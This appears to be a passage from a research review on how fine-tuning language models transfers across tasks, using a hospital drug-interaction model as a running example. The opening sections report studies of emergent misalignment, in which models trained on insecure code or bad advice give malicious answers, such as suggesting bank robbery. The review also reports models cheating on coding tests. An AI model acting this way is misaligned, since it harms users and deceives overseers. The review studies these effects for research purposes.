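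As a control, Betley's group also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. These models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the code-trained models did, so the effect is more than a loss of refusals. In another control, users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security course, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote it.

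Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then scored their alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code, but was 94 after training on secure code. Qwen3's score fell from 93 to 61 with insecure code and to 82 with secure code, so some of the damage in that model came from fine-tuning itself.

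Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause broad misbehaviour, as bad code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any one domain was enough to cause broad misbehaviour, and correct advice caused none. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it doesn't depend on eroding that training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers caused it too, though a reward carries far less information than a written example.

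A hospital has some reason to worry about this, because mild misbehaviour appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong. However, the rates of misbehaviour are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual scores don't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

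### A character the model already represents

According to the leading explanation, a model has to learn during pretraining to represent what kind of person is writing, so that it can predict text by many kinds of author, including careless and malicious ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the representations of characters, or personas, that would give such advice, because this reduces the training error. The same personas affect answers about money and marriage, so those answers change too.

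*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises a more general version of this idea, the persona selection model. In this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and later training brings out and refines one of them. This resembles Xie and colleagues' account of how a model infers a task from a prompt, except that here the model infers an author. It is also a case of concept sharing, because many tasks rely on the same representation of who is answering.

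Wang's group found internal evidence for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected those that became more active after training on bad advice, then adjusted each one to see whether behaviour changed. The most influential feature responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

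The misbehaviour was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, the code-trained model gave malicious answers 0.1% of the time, and the same amount of training on correct health advice brought the rate to 0.5%. By the reasoning of Jain and colleagues, such quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had not removed the good behaviour. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw similarly fast recovery in Qwen2.5 14B, and that recovery largely disappeared once they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. If answer length can produce quick recovery, then quick recovery is weaker evidence that the good behaviour was still there.

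Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. He gave the same Qwen model identical answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in internal activity. The differences for code, medicine, finance and sport shared a large component. Removing this component throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component with the same number of dimensions had almost no effect. Adding the shared component to the model before harmful fine-tuning produced malicious answers up to 45.4% of the time.

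This is the most direct test of the explanation, but it has weaknesses. With the component removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the removal may have blocked learning the advice as well as generalizing from it. Nadaf used an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment can't show that pretraining created the component. The security-course control also failed in this model, which gave malicious answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

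### One evil character or many local effects?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that behaviour changes most on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. They reject the idea that the model switches to a general evil persona. (This is a different Li from the one who studied interference between tasks.) They measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt before fine-tuning, and how harmful the answer was afterwards. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, so predicting a single answer would be harder.

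Their other results are stronger evidence against a single persona. Training data written as code caused about half as much misbehaviour as the same content written as advice or chat. They also extracted the internal direction that separated bad answers from good ones in each fine-tuned model. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of malicious answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. If one persona caused the misbehaviour in both cases, the rate should have fallen.

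Both accounts hold that the model's representations before fine-tuning determine where the change appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that they could use activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well the model would behave on each question afterwards. A persona could also be part of why a model treats two prompts as similar. The accounts differ mainly on whether one persona is behind every case, and the evidence seems to favour several overlapping ones. Even Wang's group found that obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while insecure code produced a different mix of features and misbehaviour.

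The model components involved also partly overlap. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, by their role in the misbehaviour. Three of the top five heads were the same whether the model was trained on medical, financial or sports advice.

Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. The share of its ratings at either end of the scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

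### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads through shared representations, good behaviour should spread too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes taking a model that had no safety training and fine-tuning it for safety in two narrow categories, harassment and illegal acts. The model also became safer in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the data.

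In the largest test, published by OpenAI in June 2026 as *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for beneficial traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 15 traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. The team compared this model with one given the same amount of training on only the usual data, and repeated the experiment with different conversations and rewards.

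| Replacement data (5% of training) | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traits in all 12 domains | 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit | 44 improved, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
| Traits, without health or science | Health and mental health | Improved |
| Traits in health only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 improved, by 11.3 points on average across all 19 |
| All domains, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement |

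The data in the first row was deliberately varied, so it isn't evidence about narrow training. The second row is a less strict test than it looks, because the replacement data still covered the other domains and the researchers removed health only from that 5%. OpenAI uses health data throughout its training, so the model was already familiar with the subject. The result shows that traits can transfer to health from other fields.

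Training on health alone tests the effect of narrow data most directly. On coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though none of the replacement data was about code. The gain on the questions that Betley's group used to measure misalignment was only 3.7 points and not statistically significant. The training was narrow only in subject, because it rewarded beneficial behaviour in a range of situations.

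The last row shows that the same conversations had little effect without the reward. Some of the improvement could come from refusing more, since the model trained on all 12 domains refused 23.9% of the alignment questions, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

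### Do dispositions spread while skills stay put?

These results would be compatible with the transfer matrices if dispositions spread to other tasks and skills didn't. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as honestly or maliciously, and it can affect almost any answer. A skill is the ability to get something right, such as estimating a material's dielectric constant, and often depends on knowledge and steps that other tasks don't use.

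Costa and Vicente's results fit this idea. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores by 25 to 51 points in the four model families, but no family's score fell detectably on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge. The study used only 228 MMLU questions, so it could have missed a drop of a few points.

A stricter test would require training to give a model an ability it lacked, on tasks it hadn't trained on. Hewitt's study didn't meet it, since three simple rules worked about as well as training. The misaligned models didn't need a new ability either, because they could already write harmful answers. When Li and Dai's group told models to act evil, the answers averaged 50 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 28 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

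The OpenAI study comes closest. The model trained on all 12 domains also did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (76.2% against 71.5%), and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%). The model may have gained new skills, or it may have scored higher without knowing anything new because it checked its work and avoided shortcuts. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline averaged 0.395 and the trained model 0.455, but a prompt that asked for careful medical guidance raised the baseline to 0.483 without the training.

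So none of these studies clearly shows that training transferred an ability the starting model lacked. To find out whether the OpenAI model gained a new ability, researchers could give the baseline many attempts at each problem, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did with their arithmetic stories. If the baseline sometimes solved the problems that the trained model solves, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable.

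The distinction between dispositions and skills is also unclear in places. Writing a recipe is a skill, yet Hewitt's models began to do it on request after training only on poems, and a before-and-after score would count that as transfer from poetry to cooking. Dispositions also don't always spread. They mostly didn't in GPT-4o mini, and the form of the data made a large difference. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether the base model can already do something and whether many tasks share the representation behind it.

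Most real tasks need both a skill and a disposition. Training the hospital's model to write careful summaries could make its warnings about drug interactions clearer, even if the model learned nothing about drugs.

If researchers call a behaviour a disposition because it spreads, the claim that dispositions spread becomes circular, and no result can count against it. They would have to sort behaviours into the two groups before training. The hospital could do this by giving its base model a clear prompt and 100 attempts at each of a set of notes. If the model often names the dangerous pair within 100 attempts but rarely on the first, training it to be careful on other tasks might help. If it never names the pair, these studies give little reason to expect that such training would help.

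## Fine-tuning on many different tasks

Hewitt's models began to follow instructions after training only on poems or recipes. Developers who want a general assistant still train it on a wide range of tasks, hoping that it will then handle new ones. Instruction tuning is therefore the largest practical test of whether training on diverse tasks fixes poor transfer.

### Holding out a whole kind of task

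What a test of instruction tuning proves depends on which tasks the researchers keep out of training. Several public datasets cover the same task, such as sentence inference. A model trained on four of them and tested on a fifth is given new sentences but performs the same task, so the test doesn't show that it can do a new one. The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained its model to summarise notes from four wards, tested it on notes from a fifth, and reported success on a new task.

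In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues used a stricter test. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing in its cluster. Each cluster tested needed its own training run. They also excluded from training any clusters too similar to the one being tested. When they tested sentence inference, for example, they removed paraphrase detection, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one follows from the other.

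Tasks can also share the same texts. For example, a dataset of passages and questions could supply one task of answering the questions and another of writing them, so a model trained on one would already have seen the texts used in the other. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. The researchers held out 12 categories, containing 154 tasks, for testing and dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task.

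By these standards, the hospital should leave the interaction task out of fine-tuning, along with closely related tasks, such as checking prescriptions against a patient's allergies, and any task built from the same annotated notes. Even then, the base model may have been trained on the task during pretraining.

### From 62 datasets to 1,800 tasks

Wei and colleagues' model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. To test the effect of variety, they held out three task clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average held-out score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. But each cluster also added more datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more datasets.

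The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size, with scores on held-out tasks improving in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but falling in models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

FLAN probably improved partly because it learned to understand instructions. The base model was poor at responding to them, so its score before fine-tuning was low. On seven tasks phrased as sentences to complete, where an instruction adds little, FLAN beat the base model on only three. Success on a held-out cluster of tasks therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model how to do those tasks.

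The collections soon grew. Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 757 English tasks, and it beat OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT by 9.9 points on 119 held-out tasks. The score measured overlap with reference answers, which may favour a model that has learned the terse style of such datasets. Google then merged several collections into one of 1,836 tasks and trained its T5 models and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on it, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. *OPT-IML* (2022), which describes a rival set of models, reports that Google's models made impressive gains on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and that the OPT-IML models did less well on both.

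*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly the returns from adding tasks diminish. T5 models of five sizes were trained on random subsets of the collection, from 8 tasks up to all of them. On eight tasks that were in every subset, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Each doubling gave roughly the same improvement, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helped about as much as going from 25 to 50. The paper describes a steady rise, unlike the abrupt change at about 400 rules in the string-editing models.

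Only the smallest T5 model's performance peaked before training included the full collection of tasks. This makes it doubtful that 40 tasks were enough to use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, though the two studies started from different base models.

However, MMLU is a weaker test than a held-out cluster, because Google's collection included the original FLAN datasets, some of which are multiple-choice exams like MMLU. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the test's format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice matters for newer base models.

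Longpre and colleagues also trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different collections. It scored 35.6% on MMLU with the roughly 1,600 tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, 41.4% with FLAN's original 62 datasets, and 50.3% with the full merged collection. The number of tasks is evidently a poor guide to a collection's value, and the researchers warn against expecting gains from more tasks without attention to their diversity and quality.

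Instruction tuning also helped when models were later fine-tuned on a single task, a benefit that tests without further training would not show. The instruction-tuned models learned faster and ended with higher scores than the original T5. The theorems on shared representations predict this kind of benefit.

### A narrow source that did as well

Chan, Pieler and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*, made a much larger set of tasks, 413,299 in all, from tables on 23,744 websites. In each task, the model predicts one column of a table from the others. For example, a table of national dishes becomes the task of naming a country's dish. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to do such tasks from a few examples in the prompt, then tested it on 52 ordinary language tasks.

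Fine-tuning on random samples of the table tasks raised average accuracy by about 5 to 7 points. Using more than 40 tasks didn't help, and using more than 5,000 made the results worse, even though each new task added as many as ten training examples. Taking at most one task from each website, which should make the mixture more varied, made little difference.

The best training set, drawn only from Google's support website, raised accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 6.7 for 40 human-curated language datasets. Some sites about video games did about as well as a mixture of 5,000 table tasks, although none of the tests concerned games. The researchers also sorted tasks by hand into ones that looked useful and ones that looked like junk, and the two groups differed by less than a point.

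The gap between 7.5 and 6.7 doesn't mean much, because Google's support pages were the best of about 70 narrow training sets and probably came first partly by luck. The finding that several narrow, unrelated sources matched the varied mixture is harder to dismiss. Chan and colleagues conclude that the training improved a general ability to use examples in a prompt. Hewitt's results with poems and recipes also support this conclusion.

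So more variety isn't always better, at least for this kind of gain. GPT-2 was a weak model even in 2022, and it may have had more to learn about using examples than a current model does. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether variety helps a model learn a new procedure, because in every table task the model fills in a missing cell.

### Three things called diversity

Researchers use "diversity" to mean the number of tasks, the variety in their wording or the variety of operations they require. Suppose the hospital's model can list the drugs in a note. The hospital could increase the number of tasks by adding 29 more extraction tasks, such as listing dosages or diagnoses. It could vary the wording by phrasing the original request in ten ways. Or it could vary the operations by adding tasks that involve comparing two drugs, putting events in order or noticing that something is missing.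 Varying the operations comes closest to what the theorists mean by diversity.

Varied wording in training mostly seems to make models easier to prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, and held-out scores were much lower when they trained without instructions. That shows instructions matter, but not that ten phrasings are better than one. Longpre and colleagues mixed training prompts that contained worked examples with others that didn't. When they left out the prompts with examples, the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 38.7% on test prompts with examples, and from 50.3% to 47.3% on test prompts without them.

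The same study has better evidence about operations. The collection includes inverted tasks, such as writing a question for a given answer. When the researchers removed these, the average on the eight familiar tasks stayed at 73.8%, but the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Inverted tasks add new operations on texts that are already in the data, so the drop suggests that the operations themselves matter. But they also increase the number of tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

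Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Instruction Tuning Large Language Models on Graphs*, tested operations in a narrower setting. Their models answered questions about networks of Amazon products or academic papers, such as which products a brand makes or how to get from one paper to another. The researchers grouped the tasks by type of answer, then trained one copy of Mistral 7B on every type and another on all but three. The table shows two of the held-out types: listing connected pairs, and extracting the part of the network around a given item.

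| Held-out task | General Mistral model | Trained without this type | Trained with it | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, products | 8.4 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 0.66 |
| Subnetworks, products | 8.9 | 53.7 | 83.3 | 0.60 |
| Pairs, papers | 10.8 | 40.9 | 79.6 | 0.44 |
| Subnetworks, papers | 7.7 | 36.6 | 84.1 | 0.38 |

The shares are approximate, because the starting scores come from a general instruction-tuned version of Mistral and the comparison model was trained on all the types at once. They are still higher than most of those in the transfer matrices, probably because training included the necessary steps. A model that can find an item's neighbours needs to learn little more to list the pairs that item belongs to. Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem gives the most reason to expect success with this kind of recombination.

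Much smaller changes sometimes caused failures. A Llama 2 model trained to find paths from one paper to another did badly when the path had to start from something other than a paper. About 77% of its paths began in the wrong place, usually at a paper. Its training covered several operations but had too little variety within this one.

Moving to the other network lowered the Mistral models' performance by only 1% to 4% on average, while leaving out an answer type lowered it by 25 to 47 points on the tasks in the table. So in this study, a new task was much harder than a new domain. But the researchers had replaced every name with a label such as "product11", so the two domains differed less than discharge notes and contracts do.

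### Variety against quantity

In most of these experiments, adding variety also added data. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of examples fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to answer questions with software tools such as search engines and drug databases. It is hard to write varied questions that the tools can definitely answer, so they had a stronger model run the tools first, then write a question that the results answered. They used 373 tools, most from finance, medicine, biology and academic publishing, and gave each question a different selection of 15 to 50.

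The main comparison was between fine-tuning on 12,000 examples from all four fields and fine-tuning on 48,000 examples that used only web search and browsing. The varied set led to better results on nine of the ten test scores and a tie on the other. The table groups the ten scores into six kinds of test and adds results for each field alone.

| Training data | General research | Financial search | Financial analysis | Medical records | Software repair | Many apps |
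|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 38.4 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| 48,000, search only | 30.5 | 32.8 | 4.7 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 12,000, finance | 19.6 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 38.8 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 12,000, medicine | 20.8 | 37.0 | 12.0 | 47.1 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| 12,000, biology | 25.3 | 38.2 | 6.0 | 39.9 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 12,000, academic | 30.1 | 37.6 | 10.0 | 42.3 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| 12,000, all four fields | 31.6 | 45.9 | 18.0 | 47.6 | 12.5 | 2.9 |

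Most of the varied set's lead over the search-only set comes from finance and medicine, which the varied set covers directly. On general research, the lead is only about a point. That test also isn't entirely independent of the training data, because the researchers modeled the form of their training questions on sample questions from three of its four benchmarks.

The rows for single fields make a fairer comparison, since those sets have the same number of examples as the combined set. The combined set beat every single field on everything except software repair. It even beat the finance set on both financial tests, although it contained fewer finance examples. This is good evidence that variety helps when the amount of data is fixed. Some margins are small, however, such as the half a point by which the combined set beat the medicine set on medical records.

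Software repair is the test furthest from the training data, and training on varied data improved the score only slightly. The combined set raised it from 10.8 to 12.5, while the academic set alone raised it to 14.2. The search set alone lowered it to 4.2, and avoiding this drop was the clearest benefit of the varied data.

Chen and colleagues also compared the effect of new kinds of tool with that of new combinations of familiar ones, and found that both helped but new kinds of tool helped more. With 48,000 finance examples, which used more and more combinations of the same 174 tools, the average over the ten scores was 27.0. With 48,000 examples from all four fields it was 31.8, and even with the 12,000 varied examples it was 29.9.

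The claim that variety beats quantity needs qualifying, because the experiment compares varied examples with a larger supply of similar ones, but not with more training. Every run had 300 training steps, whatever the size of its dataset. At 64 sequences per step, a run gets through 19,200 sequences, so the model never saw most of the 48,000 examples unless each sequence held several.

### Three tasks or ten

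*Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim on much weaker evidence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on ten kinds of optimisation puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities or packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. The reward depended on how good the solution was. They then tested the model on five benchmarks of logic, mathematics, scientific knowledge and instruction following.

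| Puzzle types in training | Average on the five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

The paper concludes that "task diversity drives generalization more than data quantity". But training on three types of puzzle already gave 2.6 of the 3.2 points, and the remaining 0.6 could easily be noise, since the paper gives no error bars. In another experiment, the researchers trained only on the shortest-route puzzle and varied the mix and order of easy and hard examples. The average ranged from 51.5 to 52.9, more than twice the difference between training on three types and ten.

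The total amount of data appears to be constant, because the ten-type model had 3.3 times less data per task than the three-type model, according to the paper. That is the right way to isolate the effect of diversity, but if the quantity of data never changed, the experiment can't show whether diversity or quantity matters more.

The model also doesn't seem to have learned much that was specific to the puzzles. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone gave an average of 53.9, slightly higher than the average from training on all ten puzzles. The largest gain from the puzzles was in instruction following, which rose from 73.5 to 79.6, and three types of puzzle alone raised it to 78.5. The model may have picked up a general habit of checking constraints, which would be more a disposition than a skill.

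Training on a variety of tasks does not guarantee a gain either. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on solutions to all ten types of puzzle lowered its average score on the five benchmarks to 38.4.

### New tasks in a trained domain

The case most like the hospital's comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2.5 models to the network's posts through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers. In one experiment, they removed the fine-tuning data for choosing hashtags and for answering questions about posts, then tested models on both tasks. They also tested sorting posts into categories, which they say had no training data. They compared models fine-tuned only on social-network tasks with models that also had general instruction data.

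The general data helped on the three held-out tasks, and the effect was more visible in larger models. The paper shows the results only as a chart, and the researchers say the effect needs further study. They don't say that they kept the total amount of data equal, so the gain could come from more data rather than more variety. General instruction data also tends to include reading comprehension, so answering questions about posts may not have been new to those models.

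The final models' scores are also informative, because the list of 12 fine-tuning tasks omits two of the benchmark's tasks: finding named entities in posts and a classification task concerning gender.

| Task | 7B, before | 7B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing hashtags (listed) | 73.8 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Sorting posts into categories (unclear) | 49.5 | 72.2 | 59.9 | 81.5 |
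| Finding named entities (not listed) | 45.4 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 51.7 |
| Gender classification (not listed) | 88.1 | 70.5 | 90.7 | 81.9 |

Sorting posts improved by more than 20 points at both model sizes, but it may not have been a new task, because the paper names it as a fine-tuning task in one place and says in another that it had no supervised data. If the list is otherwise complete, the two unlisted tasks show little sign of transfer. Entity recognition improved in the small model and got slightly worse in the large one, and gender classification got much worse in both. Training on a dozen tasks from the same social network did not reliably help with others from that network.

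The hospital could run the comparison that most of these studies lack. It would prepare three training sets of 6,000 examples each, one with two tasks, one with thirty extraction tasks, and one with thirty tasks that require different operations. Staff could write the extra tasks or have a model generate them from medical texts. All three sets would exclude drug interactions, similar tasks and the notes used for testing. The hospital would then test the three fine-tuned models on drug interactions, along with the base model given a few worked examples. If the model trained on different operations did clearly better than the others, the hospital would have a reason to invest in creating varied tasks. If all three only matched the prompted base model, fine-tuning probably taught them to respond to the request but little about drug interactions.

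## Reinforcement learning and demonstrations compared across domains

Poor transfer may come from the training method as well as from narrow data. In the *Forge* experiments, reinforcement learning on optimisation puzzles slightly improved a model's results on other benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same puzzles made them much worse. If that pattern is general, a hospital whose model gets worse at everything except its training tasks may get better results without adding tasks, by rewarding the model for good answers of its own instead of giving it answers to copy.

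### Copying answers and rewarding them

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a reference answer. Training reduces

> −log(probability the model gives to the reference answer)

This loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and tokens the model gave a lower probability add more to it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. Training therefore pushes the model hardest where the demonstrator writes differently from it, whether the difference is a crucial step or just a habit of phrasing.

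Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. Nearly all the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or a close variant of it. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

> advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the hospital's model writes eight warnings about the same note, and two of them name the dangerous pair of drugs. If a correct warning gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the correct warnings have an advantage of about 1.7 and the incorrect ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct warnings more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

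All eight answers are already in the model's own style, so training mostly shifts probability among things the model would write anyway, which may disturb its other abilities less. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence for this from Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning and moved the model's outputs further from where they started. This is only a reason to expect less damage, because a model can stay close to its starting point without getting better at new tasks.

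### One model trained on mathematics in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Two others learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. One was trained on solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, and the other on solutions written with that mode off.

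The researchers tested each copy on four mathematics benchmarks, four on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and four on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
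| Imitation, without thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each benchmark, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, which gives a relative gain. They average these within each group of benchmarks and compute

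> transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on the other group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics

A positive index means the other group improved too. Unlike the share transferred, the index doesn't compare the result with direct training on the target task. On non-reasoning tests, the index was 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation with thinking.

The index is fragile because a test with a low starting score can dominate it. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7 and all three trained copies scored between 65 and 70. For other reasoning, the paper reports indices of about 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for imitation with thinking. Applying its formula to its scores gives about 84 and 86, which puts imitation slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, the indices would be about 15 for reinforcement learning and −1 for imitation.

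A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index. The copy trained to imitate solutions without thinking text lost fewer points on non-reasoning tests than the other copy trained by imitation, but its index was −250 because it had barely improved at mathematics. The raw scores are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Reinforcement learning scored higher than both kinds of imitation on every non-reasoning test and on three of the four other reasoning tests.

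Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, and those trained by reinforcement learning generally transferred better. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

The explanation that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model has mixed support here. Reinforcement learning changed the output probabilities much less than imitation did. But on non-reasoning tests, it shifted internal representations almost as much (36.9) as imitation with thinking did (38.2), even though the reinforcement learning model improved and the imitation model lost more than half its score. Imitation without thinking caused a much larger shift (113.7) but less damage, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the losses.

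### Better demonstrations

Lin and colleagues argue that imitation's poor results are largely due to the data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two games: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and General Points, where the player combines four cards to make 24. They tested the models on slightly changed instructions, such as writing 1 instead of "up" or counting a king as 5 instead of 10. In most cases, success on these variants rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

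To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of each game. The prompt gave the new instructions, but the scoring accepted only answers that followed the old ones. In most cases, the models did about as well on the fake version as on the original game. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

The remedy was to vary the training instructions. In Sokoban, each training example used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt. Success on unfamiliar instructions then rose sharply, while success in the fake game collapsed. The models also needed demonstrations with worked reasoning to handle harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or a fifth card. With both changes, training on demonstrations matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tests.

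This is a good reason for the hospital to vary the wording of its training requests. It doesn't fully answer Huan and colleagues, because the tests are rewordings and harder versions of the same two games and don't show whether a model trained on Sokoban can still hold a conversation. The worked reasoning also came from a model that had learned each game by reinforcement learning, so imitation partly depended on the method it was being compared with.

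A later experiment used narrow data in both stages of training. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. After the model imitated 1,000 counterexamples, its success rate on new false statements rose only from 30% to 35%, a difference that could be noise. The share of true theorems it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, because every demonstration had been a refutation and the model now tried to refute every statement.

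The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning, again using only false statements. Recognition of true theorems rose to 65% when the reward depended on refuting the conclusion. It reached only 34% when the model also got partial credit, for instance for meeting the statement's other conditions, although both versions found counterexamples 50% of the time. So narrow data didn't make the damage inevitable, and the result depended heavily on the choice of reward. Imitation took less than five minutes, while reinforcement learning took about nine hours.

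### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Guru to test how much reinforcement learning in one domain helps in others. It covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

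Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training on the same domain, although the larger model also improved modestly on tables after training on other domains. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well on each test as training on that test's domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture contained 3,000 problems from each domain, so it was six times as large as a single-domain set as well as more varied.

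In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in Qwen3-4B-Base. They used 5,000 training problems per domain. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first training step to the last.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
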